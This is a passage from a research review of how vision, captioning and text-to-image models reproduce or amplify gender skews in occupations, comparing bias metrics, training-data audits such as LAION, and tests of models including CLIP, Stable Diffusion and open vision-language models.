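Their measure, directional predictability amplification (DPA), asks how well one label can be guessed from another. To study the effect of gender on activity, they train a small network to guess the activity from a person's gender, first using the dataset's labels and then using the model's predictions. Before the comparison, they randomly change some of the dataset's labels so that these contain as many errors as the predictions. If Ψ is the accuracy of the guesses, the score is:

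$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi_{\text{model}} - \Psi_{\text{data}}}{\Psi_{\text{model}} + \Psi_{\text{data}}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. Swapping the roles of gender and activity gives the other direction.

Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on 6,156 COCO images in which each of 12 kinds of object appeared equally often with women and men. As they hid more of the person, a network relied increasingly on the surroundings to predict gender. Object-to-gender DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the two older measures stayed at zero. In one example, the network focused on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 balanced objects.

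DPA isn't always the better choice, as its inventors acknowledge. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires a quarter of each, the result is unbiased under the directional measure because the hiring rates are equal, but biased under DPA because more men than women are hired. DPA may then underestimate how much bias a model adds. It also gives only an overall score for each direction, so amplification for one activity can hide a reduction for another.

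The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models. Tokas and colleagues trained nine networks on 24,301 imSitu pictures with a moderate skew. The scores for three of them, multiplied by 100, are:

| Network | 2017 measure | Directional, gender to activity | DPA, gender to activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | +0.21 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Swin Tiny | −0.07 | −0.15 | +0.32 |
| VGG16 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.33 |

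MaxViT amplifies bias according to the 2017 measure and reduces it according to DPA, and VGG16 does the opposite. To decide between the measures, Tokas and colleagues used a separate technique to estimate how much the concept of gender influenced each network's predictions. DPA ranked the nine networks in almost the same order as this technique, which supports DPA if the technique is accepted as the standard. The scores are all tiny, partly because they are spread over 205 activities, so the differences between networks may not matter much in practice.

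Other papers extend the measures to combinations of labels. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) adapts the directional formula to cover combinations such as basketballs and sneakers appearing together. Tokas and colleagues object that its score can't distinguish an increase in bias from a reduction. The measure in *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) adjusts for groups that are over- or underrepresented.

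### Do newer architectures amplify more?

The 2017 imSitu model used a convolutional network, which processes a picture by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Many later systems use vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer. This ability could in principle make it easier for these systems to detect gender cues across the whole scene.

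Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, compared four convolutional networks with four transformers on Google pictures of chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers. They trained every network once on equal numbers of women and men, and once on data in which 90% of the people in each occupation had the stereotypical gender. They then tested both versions on balanced pictures. Training on the skewed data lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points for the convolutional networks and 17 for the transformers.

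Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. However, a loss of accuracy doesn't establish amplification, since a model that only reproduced a nine-to-one skew would also do worse on a balanced test. The transformers were also weaker to begin with. The published losses imply that they were right about 45% of the time after balanced training, compared with about 65% for the convolutional networks. Hall and colleagues found that weak networks rely more on easy group cues, so the difference could come from poor performance on a small dataset instead of the architecture. One convolutional network, ResNet152, lost 18 points of accuracy, which is more than two of the four transformers did.

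The imSitu comparison by Tokas and colleagues doesn't show a consistent difference either. On the skewed data, three of the four transformers had the lowest DPA scores, but the fourth, Swin Tiny, had the second highest. MaxViT had the lowest score on the skewed data but the second highest on the balanced data. The convolutional VGG16 had the highest score on both.

Differences in bias amplification between networks can also be due to chance. Retraining a network from a different random starting point barely changes its accuracy but can change its bias amplification considerably. Wang and Russakovsky trained three convolutional architectures five times each on celebrity faces and could not tell which amplified bias most. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported results without a margin of error.

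### Models pretrained on web data

Current systems usually start from a model such as CLIP. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on 200 imSitu activities. They added random errors to the true activity labels to match the model's accuracy, then measured how much better one could guess a person's gender from the predicted activity than from these altered labels.

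| Model | Accuracy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training on imSitu | 30.7% | 7.1 points |
| Network trained on CLIP's image features | 44.1% | 8.7 points |

The network trained on imSitu got many more activities right than the version without that training, but it also had a higher amplification score, so more accurate models don't necessarily amplify less. Most of the effect preceded training on imSitu, so it can't come from imSitu's labels. "Amplification" is a slightly misleading term for the version not trained on imSitu, because the score compares it with imSitu rather than with the web data CLIP learned from.

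Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, make the same distinction for captioning models. They adapted the directional approach to whole sentences and compared captions from 13 models with human captions from COCO. Of the ten models trained on COCO, eight amplified bias from object to gender, with scores from 6 to 27 on a scale from −100 to 100. The other three models scored below zero, but Nair and colleagues don't count this as a reduction of bias because those models weren't trained on COCO.

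In the other direction, from gender to object, all 13 models had negative scores. These scores are doubtful evidence for Nair and colleagues' conclusion that the models became fairer, because the score multiplies the accuracy of guessing gender from the rest of the caption by how often captions mention the objects. BLIP scored −34, meaning its value was about half that of the human captions. The accuracy of the guesses could hardly have fallen that far, since random guessing is right half the time. Much of the drop probably reflects captions that mention fewer objects. Hirota and colleagues' measure, which doesn't include how often objects are mentioned, gives BLIP a score of +11.

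For the newest vision-language models, researchers often don't know the gender shares in the training data and can only compare error rates for women and men. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) compared these rates for six models in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. When the models captioned COCO pictures, their rates of wrong gender words differed by less than 2 percentage points between women and men. The gaps were much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work, as in "the doctor and his stethoscope". One model, MiniCPM, had an error rate 27.5 points higher for women than for men.

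Xiang and colleagues then put eight example pictures, all of women, into the prompt. MiniCPM's gap reversed, and its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men than for women. The trained model had not changed, so skewed examples in a prompt can outweigh what a model learned from its training data.

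## How far training data explain the bias of CLIP and image generators

A model can reproduce the gender skew in its training data or amplify it. Researchers need access to the training images to tell which has happened, so most of the evidence concerns models trained on LAION.

Some researchers also use "amplification" when they compare a model's output with the workforce. For example, Gupta and Brown (2026) compare Stable Diffusion's pictures with US employment figures in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that such a comparison can't show whether a model exaggerated the skew in its training data or copied data that were already more skewed than the workforce.

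### Gender labels for LAION-400M

The largest attempt to link a dataset's skew to the bias of models is the LAION-400M audit by Girrbach and colleagues. A detector drew 276.8 million boxes to mark people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. In a manual check of 200 pictures, the boxes were right in 82.5%, and more than half of the errors were boxes around things that weren't people.

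The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Men were therefore about 55% of the people with a gender label, a fairly mild imbalance. Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women, so a caption that mentions a nurse usually comes with a picture of only one gender, which makes it easy to learn an association between the job and that gender.

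To find the gender skew for a word such as "nurse", Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-text for it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They did this for 2,261 of the words Guilbeault and colleagues had used for kinds of people, and for 356 words from another list. Every word had to appear at least 100 times.

For CLIP, they measured whether the text for a category *c* was closer to pictures of women (*F*) or of men (*M*):

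$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

CLIP uses the cosine to measure how well a picture matches a text, and a positive *d* means the category is closer to women. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used prompts of the form "A picture of a nurse". For each category, they generated pictures until 100 showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, or until they had made 500 attempts, and then calculated the share of women.

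The skew in the data predicted the bias in the models fairly well:

| Model | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with pictures from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, tested with two other sets of pictures | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The CLIP results were similar across 12 versions of the model. These figures are for Guilbeault and colleagues' word list. The correlations were lower for the other list, probably because it includes general adjectives that often appear in captions unrelated to people.

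### What R² measures

R² measures how much better one can guess a model's bias for each category by using the data. Without the data, the best guess for every category is the average bias. With the data, it is a point on the straight line that fits the results best:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (m_c - \hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c - \bar m)^2}$$

Here *m* is the model's bias for a category, $\hat m$ is the line's estimate of it, and $\bar m$ is the average bias across categories. With an R² of 0.64, the line's squared errors add up to 36% of those from guessing the average every time. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so using the line instead of the average reduces the typical error by 40%.

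A high R² doesn't rule out amplification. In this invented example, the data predict all three models perfectly, so R² is 1 for each:

| Occupation | Women in the data | Model that copies | Model that exaggerates | Model that weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 20% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Doctor | 40% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Teacher | 60% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% |

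The slope of the line distinguishes these models, since it is 1 for the model that copies, 1.5 for the one that exaggerates and 0.5 for the one that weakens. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the model's shares and divided by the spread of the data's. With Stable Diffusion's correlation of 0.80, the slope exceeds 1 only if the model's shares are more than 1.25 times as spread out as the data's. For CLIP, even the slope would not show whether the model copies, exaggerates or weakens the bias, because a similarity score and a share of women are on different scales.

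Some of the unexplained 36% is noise rather than amplification, since a share based on 100 generated pictures is typically off by up to 5 points. Girrbach and colleagues also mention indirect associations as a possible source. A model may transfer some of a word's strong gender skew to another word that often appears with it in captions. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

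### Correlation and cause

The Stable Diffusion result shows why the correlation doesn't prove that bias in the training data causes bias in the model. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, the dataset that Girrbach and colleagues labelled. Yet LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as it predicted CLIP's, presumably because both datasets were collected from the web. LAION-400M might also predict the bias of a model trained on another large web collection.

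There is some evidence that the two LAION datasets have a similar gender balance. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. One classifier labelled 57% to 61% of them as male, depending on the part of the dataset, and another labelled more than 70% as male. Men were the majority in both LAION datasets, but the choice of classifier can change the estimate of their share by more than 10 points. The study doesn't cover occupations, so it doesn't show whether the share of women among nurses or engineers is also similar.

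Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP network to turn the prompt into numbers, and OpenAI trained that network on its own private dataset. Some of the association between "nurse" and women could also come from that network.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to have higher bias scores.

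However, these scores measure associations with pleasantness, not occupations. The analysis also pools several kinds of test, including one that checks whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than it does insects, which is not a social bias. A well-filtered dataset could raise the pooled score partly by strengthening that association. The study counted an association between women and pleasantness as gender bias, and in two of the four versions of the gender test, better-performing models showed a weaker association.

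### Short prompts and detailed captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification directly. They chose 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures for each of four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of a nurse"
- "A portrait photo of a nurse"
- "A photo of a nurse smiling"
- "A photo of a nurse at work"

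For comparison, they randomly sampled 500 captions per occupation from LAION-5B that contained the job title, along with the accompanying pictures. They used CLIP to label the perceived gender in both sets of pictures, and discarded pictures that didn't show exactly one face or for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. In a check on 200 pictures, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven people.

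"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" defines amplification as how much further an occupation is from an equal split of men and women in the generated images than in the training images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 it averaged 12.57 percentage points, which suggests the model considerably exaggerates the bias in its training data. But on average, 59.5% of the training captions revealed the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a name, while the prompts never did.

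This matters because of the reporting bias described earlier, the tendency to mention what is unusual. Captions revealed gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics, but at these rates they would be only about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't reveal gender. Those captions are the ones that most resemble "a photo of a mechanic".

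Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared the generated pictures with captions that were more like the prompts. They first removed the captions that revealed gender. Separately, they used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. For "president", the random captions included heads of companies and a basketball executive, while the closest ones were mostly about US presidents, whom the generator also tended to draw. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts and generated ten pictures from each:

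| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that reveal gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without those that reveal gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions that don't reveal gender | 2.05 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore disappears when the captions resemble the prompts, and nearly all of it when they are identical. The 0.68 figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because when a caption revealed the gender, the generator followed it 98.41% of the time, which only shows that it can follow instructions. The 2.05 figure is more informative, though even those captions can contain hints of gender, such as one describing a "muscular bearded" athlete.

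The results behind the 4.35 average also differed widely between prompts. The figure was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of", which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Something other than gender words and general similarity must account for the rest. For example, the word "portrait" may itself be associated with men in the training data.

In the paper's main example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model generates. But women are 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions reveal gender and 10% in the rest, so the model's output matches the pictures whose captions, like its prompt, don't reveal gender. The paper's full results fit this explanation less well. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they list 20.6% women among engineers in the training pictures and between 0% and 2.6% in the generated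 ones, depending on the prompt. If 10% is the right comparison, the model still amplified the skew for engineers.

An obvious objection to matching captions with prompts is that people write short prompts. Someone who asks for "a photo of a nurse" sees the skew that this wording produces, even though a longer description would have given a more balanced result. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers rewrite training captions to resemble what users type. They don't recommend using captions as prompts.

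Matched captions are better for testing whether the model learned its data correctly. The original figure of 12.57 points comes closer to showing whether generated pictures of nurses would be more skewed than those already on the web.

### Occupations whose skew changes direction

The averages exclude every occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. Five occupations switched in this way under all four prompts and in both versions of Stable Diffusion that Seshadri and colleagues tested: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training data but between 5% and 18% of those that version 1.4 generated.

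Other occupations changed direction only under some prompts. These are the shares of women for version 1.4:

| Occupation | Training pictures | "Face of" | "Portrait" | "Smiling" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doctor | 40.8% | 33.7% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 57.6% |
| Surgeon | 30.2% | 82.5% | 15.6% | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| Mechanic | 17.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35.3% |

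Nurses fit the usual account of amplification, since men are a small minority in the training pictures and absent from the generated images. Surgeons don't fit it, because they are mostly men in the training pictures but mostly women in the images generated from three of the four prompts. For mechanics, the mean over the four prompts is 9.3%, almost the same as the 9% estimated for captions that don't reveal gender. No single prompt gave a result near that, so the average is misleading here.

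The exclusions greatly affect the result. With the "face of" prompt, 14 of the 62 occupations changed direction and were excluded, and the remaining 48 give the published average of 10.24 points. When all 62 are included, using the published shares, the average drops to about 1 point if a move away from the training skew counts as negative, as in the 2017 measure. It is 10.8 points if only the distance from an equal split counts.

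Stable Diffusion's pictures were much more skewed by gender than the training pictures, but often in a direction the training pictures don't explain. This analysis uses the random captions, and some reversals might disappear with better-matched ones. Sampling error could explain the reversals in a few occupations that were close to even, but not those for surgeons or supervisors. Seshadri and colleagues have no explanation for the reversals.

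### Mixed results with another way of selecting pictures

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for about 150 occupations in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*. They mainly wanted to test Fair Diffusion, a method for steering a trained image generator towards a chosen gender ratio. To see what needed correcting, they compared 1.83 million pictures from LAION-5B with 250 generated pictures per occupation.

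The study ignored the captions and used CLIP to find training pictures that looked like "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation. It counted a gender skew as reflected if one gender's share of the generated pictures was within 4 percentage points of its share of the training pictures. By this standard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified the skew for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%.

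The gender skew was larger in the generated pictures than in the training pictures for firefighters, about the same for coaches, and smaller for designers. Teachers were close to evenly split in the training pictures but not in the generated ones. For aides, the generated pictures had a smaller skew than the training pictures, and in the opposite direction.

Some of this variety may be due to chance. Even if a model were equally likely to show a man or a woman, the split in a sample of 250 pictures would be off by more than 4 points about one time in five. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the selection method is also a problem, because CLIP has gender biases. If it ranks stereotypical pictures higher, the selected training pictures will be more skewed than the full set, and the comparison will understate amplification. The researchers set a low similarity threshold to reduce this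 effect.

Both studies found that the output was on average more lopsided than the training data, with large differences between occupations. Neither supports using a single amplification factor to predict a generator's output from the skew in its training data.

### Settings that change the skew without retraining

Part of the amplification may arise after training is over. Stable Diffusion and similar models use a technique called guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates how to change the noisy picture, once with the prompt *y* and once without it. The system then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

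$$\tilde s(x; y) = s(x; y) + w\,[\,s(x; y) - s(x)\,]$$

Here *s* is the network's estimate and *w* the strength of guidance. Increasing *w* improves the match with the prompt but reduces variety.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect gender. In an idealised version of guidance, the odds of drawing a woman are the odds with the prompt raised to the power 1 + *w*, divided by the odds without a prompt raised to the power *w*. Suppose the network has learned that women are half of all people and 80% of nurses, which are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. With *w* = 1, the odds for nurses become 16 to 1, so 94% of the generated nurses are women. Real generators don't follow this rule exactly, but guidance plausibly shifts their output in the same direction, towards the majority gender.

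Roos and colleagues tested the effect by changing the settings of trained models. They used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, and a set of faces in which most people labelled "young" were women and most labelled "old" were men. With the same model and training data, the generated pictures could be less skewed than the data when guidance was weak, but were more skewed when it was strong.

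The number of steps the generator takes to remove noise also affected the gender skew. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Ratings of picture quality levelled off while the skew was still growing, so a developer might be able to use fewer steps and get slightly more variety with little loss of quality. Roos and colleagues suspect that using fewer steps introduces numerical errors that occasionally produce a rarer kind of picture.

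The lawyer test did not include an estimate of the share of men among images of lawyers in LAION, so it shows that the settings affect the skew, but not whether the model amplified it. Any measurement of amplification therefore applies only to the settings used, and two studies of the same model can get different results if they use different settings.

### Changing and tracing the training data

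Retraining a model on changed data is the most direct way to test whether the data cause a bias. OpenAI unintentionally ran such a test when it filtered the training images for DALL·E 2. In 2022, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that a model trained on the unfiltered images generated more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while one trained on the filtered images generated almost only men.

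OpenAI then gave more weight to some of the remaining pictures to undo the filter's effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering had changed the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, and the reweighting reduced both changes to about 1%. These figures describe the training data, so they don't measure how far the reweighting undid the filter's effect on the generated pictures.

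OpenAI relaxed its filters for the next version of the generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the model's bias against generating women. Women were overrepresented in the sexual imagery that the filters removed, partly because of what is on the web and perhaps partly because the filtering software was biased. These cases are better evidence of cause than a correlation is, but they mainly concern how often a model draws women rather than which jobs it shows them doing.

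Retraining a generator for every group of pictures that might matter takes too much computation, so researchers look for faster methods. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) make a trained model "unlearn" one group of training pictures, then compare how well the original and altered models account for a given generated picture. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group.

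*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) checks a tracing method by retraining the model. Removing the art images that the method scored as most influential changed the model more, and more consistently, than removing the same number at random. Murata and colleagues also tested their method on artistic styles, and neither study looked at gender or occupations. The same approach could in principle show whether Stable Diffusion's female surgeons come from pictures of surgeons, of other medical staff or from somewhere else.

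Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the reverse task, training a generator to produce a chosen gender balance, as an open problem. Matching women's share of each profession in the training data to US workforce statistics is not enough to make a generator draw women at those rates, and they know of no training method that achieves this. They also note a lack of studies that measure a bias from the original data through every stage of training.

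## How current models show and describe nurses, doctors and other workers

Developers of current models often keep their training data private, so outside researchers mostly have to test the output. Such tests can show that a model often gets female doctors' pronouns wrong or never draws a male nurse, but not whether the cause is the original data, the training method or an instruction that the developer adds to the user's prompt.

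Tests also differ in whether they have a right answer. If a photograph clearly shows a woman, using "his" for her is an error. If the person's gender is hidden, or a generator has to invent the person, a test can only measure which gender the model chooses more often.

### Choosing between "his" and "her"

The 2023 benchmark *VisoGender* has 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of women and men in each. Of these, 230 show one person with an object, and the model has to choose the pronoun in a phrase such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". The other 460 show two people, as in "the doctor and his/her patient". If one is a woman and the other a man, the model also has to work out which is the doctor. The models available in 2023 did little better than chance on those mixed pairs.

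In a second task in the benchmark, which has no right answer, a model ranks pictures by how well they match a gender-neutral phrase such as "the doctor and their patient". Most of the 2023 models ranked pictures of male professionals above those of female professionals.

Newer models don't all lean the same way on the pronoun task. These are the differences between the error rates for women and men, in percentage points, for the six open models that Xiang and colleagues tested:

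| Model | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27.5 more for women | 45.4 more for women |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.3 more for women | 3.4 more for women |
| Qwen-VL | 2.9 more for women | 8.9 more for women |
| Idefics3 | 1.4 more for women | 8.1 more for women |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.9 more for men | 3.6 more for men |
| Phi-3.5 | 13.0 more for men | 35.9 more for men |

The one-person test used 69 pictures of each gender, so each picture counts for about 1.4 points. Four of the six gaps in that column therefore amount to one to three pictures. Only MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 clearly favour one pronoun, and they favour opposite ones.

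A model can also stereotype without showing an overall gap. If it always chose "his" for doctors and "her" for nurses, it would be wrong for half the people in each occupation, but it would make as many errors for women as for men, so its gap would be zero. Finding this pattern requires results for each occupation, but the full dataset has only five one-person pictures of each gender per occupation.

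The gaps in the same models' captions were much smaller, partly because a caption with the word "person" counts as correct, whereas the pronoun test only compares "his" with "her".

### Workers whose gender is hidden

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what models do when a picture gives no clear evidence of gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured workers, generally 60 for each of 15 occupations. A person removed any pictures with visible signs of gender. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

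When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually by calling the person a man. It did this for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners.

The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" These are the shares of pictures for which each model answered "female", with women's share of the US workforce for comparison:

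| Occupation | Workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientist | 49% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Waiter | 70% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
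| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

A model that labeled every ambiguous picture with the majority gender in that occupation's workforce would label all the nurses and hairdressers as women. A model that sampled genders in proportion to the workforce would label about nine in ten of them as women. The four models labeled far fewer as women than either method would, especially among hairdressers. No model labeled most workers in any male-dominated occupation as women.

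All four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for waiters, although women are 7% of pilots and 70% of waiters, so the occupation alone doesn't explain the answers. Something in these pictures, such as the clothes, pose or build, probably influenced the models. The generator may have given some figures faint signs of gender that the person checking them missed. The question also always put "male" before "female", which could have affected the answers. Reversing the order would be a useful check.

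The researchers repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses and got similar results. They used only ten pictures of each, and the "nurse" photographs included doctors, because both wear scrubs.

In one example, Qwen2-VL had to give its reasons before guessing a florist's gender. It wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to assume that an unspecified person is a man. They doubt that the overall number of men in the training data explains the models' answers, because the models also answered "male" for occupations that aren't mostly male in the data.

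However, when a picture hides someone's gender, a caption writer may still put "man", as most of them did for the motorcyclist in Bhargava's example. If writers do the same for hairdressers seen from behind, a model could learn to say "man" when gender is hidden, even if nearly all the hairdressers whose gender is visible are women. The share of men among all the hairdressers in the data may therefore be the wrong measure. The study didn't test this explanation.

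### Measurements inside the models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the networks. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers projected these numbers into the space that the model uses for text, then found the 20 nearest words on a list of male and female terms such as "father" and "sister". Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the patch's score is their average:

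$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the patch scores 0.4. A whole picture's score is the average score of the 5% of its patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

The scores for firefighters and construction workers leaned male throughout the network. Those for nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, though less strongly near the end. Scores for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean shrank sharply or reversed in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the models filter out female associations, but not male ones, before answering.

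Several checks suggest that the score measures something related to gender. It was close to zero for scenes without people. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score, although the colour has nothing to do with the job.

The researchers also compared Qwen2-VL with a version from before instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. That version had a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction tuning may have strengthened the pattern but didn't create it.

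To test whether these associations affect the answers, the researchers removed the difference between female and male words from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. Its guesses of "female" for nurses fell from 65% to 30%, but this test used only 20 pictures per occupation, so the fall was from 13 pictures to 6. Adding a female signal to pictures from three other occupations raised such guesses from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

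These experiments are good evidence that the middle layers influence the answer. They don't show which later part of the network weakens the female signal, or that weakening is the right description of what happens there. The scores also depend on the method used to project image patches into the space for text, and the researchers didn't compare it with alternatives.

Changing a layer that contains gender information may not reduce a model's bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether a photograph showed, for example, a male nurse, and then swapped the gender in the question. They measured how strongly each layer affected the answer by replacing the numbers in one layer at a time. They then intervened in six layers of an older LLaVA model to reduce its bias. The layers that had affected the answer most were not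 reliably the best ones to change. The correlation between a layer's effect on the answer and the reduction in bias was 0.33, though six layers are too few to estimate it precisely. Changing the layer with the second-largest effect produced almost no reduction, which is enough to show that choosing layers by their effect on the answer can fail.

A model's internal associations could matter in software that uses its numbers directly, as some image search systems do. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to the gender-ambiguous florists and preschool teachers showed women. A search system might therefore treat a florist as a woman even if the same model would output "male" when prompted. But the reference pictures of women showed indoor service work and those of men showed outdoor physical work, so the pictures may have matched on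 setting rather than gender.

### A male default or a stronger stereotype

A model can portray workers in general as men too often, or it can exaggerate the gender stereotype of each occupation. Both tendencies increase the share of surgeons portrayed as men, but the first increases the share of nurses portrayed as men while the second reduces it.

Suppose that women are 87% of nurses and 22% of surgeons, the US figures that Gupta and Brown use. In this invented example, a general male default divides the odds of showing a woman by ten, whatever the occupation. A stronger stereotype squares the odds, which moves each occupation further from an even split:

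| | Women among nurses | Women among surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 87% | 22% |
| Male default | 40% | 3% |
| Stronger stereotype | 98% | 7% |
| Stronger stereotype, then male default | 82% | 1% |

A model may show too many male surgeons because it defaults to men or because it exaggerates the job's stereotype. Pictures of nurses can separate these explanations, since a male default would produce too few women and a stronger stereotype too many. But a model may have both tendencies and they may roughly cancel out, so a share of women close to the workforce figure is weak evidence that it has neither. In photo tagging, a male default would lead to errors about female nurses, while a stronger stereotype would lead to errors about male nurses.

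The forced guesses about hidden figures fit a male default much better than a stronger stereotype, although the occupation still made some difference. Image generators vary in which of these patterns they fit. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared the output of five generators with US workforce data for 365 occupations. The generators nearly always exaggerated the male majority in male-dominated occupations. In female-dominated ones, the Flux models more often exaggerated the female majority, which fits a stronger stereotype, while the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it, which fits a male default.

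### Hospital staff in generated pictures

The most detailed test of medical occupations, *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025), found an extreme stereotype for nurses. The researchers used six open models to generate portraits of five kinds of hospital worker. They wrote five versions of each prompt, one plain and four with an extra word such as "corporate" or "beautiful", and made 100 pictures for every combination. They labelled the perceived gender in all 15,000 pictures themselves, and describe it as unmistakable in most.

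None of the 3,000 nurses was a man. If the pictures had matched the US workforce, about 390 would have been. These are the shares of women for the plain prompts:

| Model | Nurse | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1 | 100% | 0% | 1% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1 | 100% | 83% | 10% | 80% | 96% |
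| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 0% | 3% | 16% | 18% |

A male default can't explain the results for nurses. Nor can a stronger stereotype explain why FLUX.1 drew mostly female surgeons, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did under several prompts. FLUX.1 doesn't draw women in every role, since 90% of its cardiologists were men.

### How wording and labelling change the result

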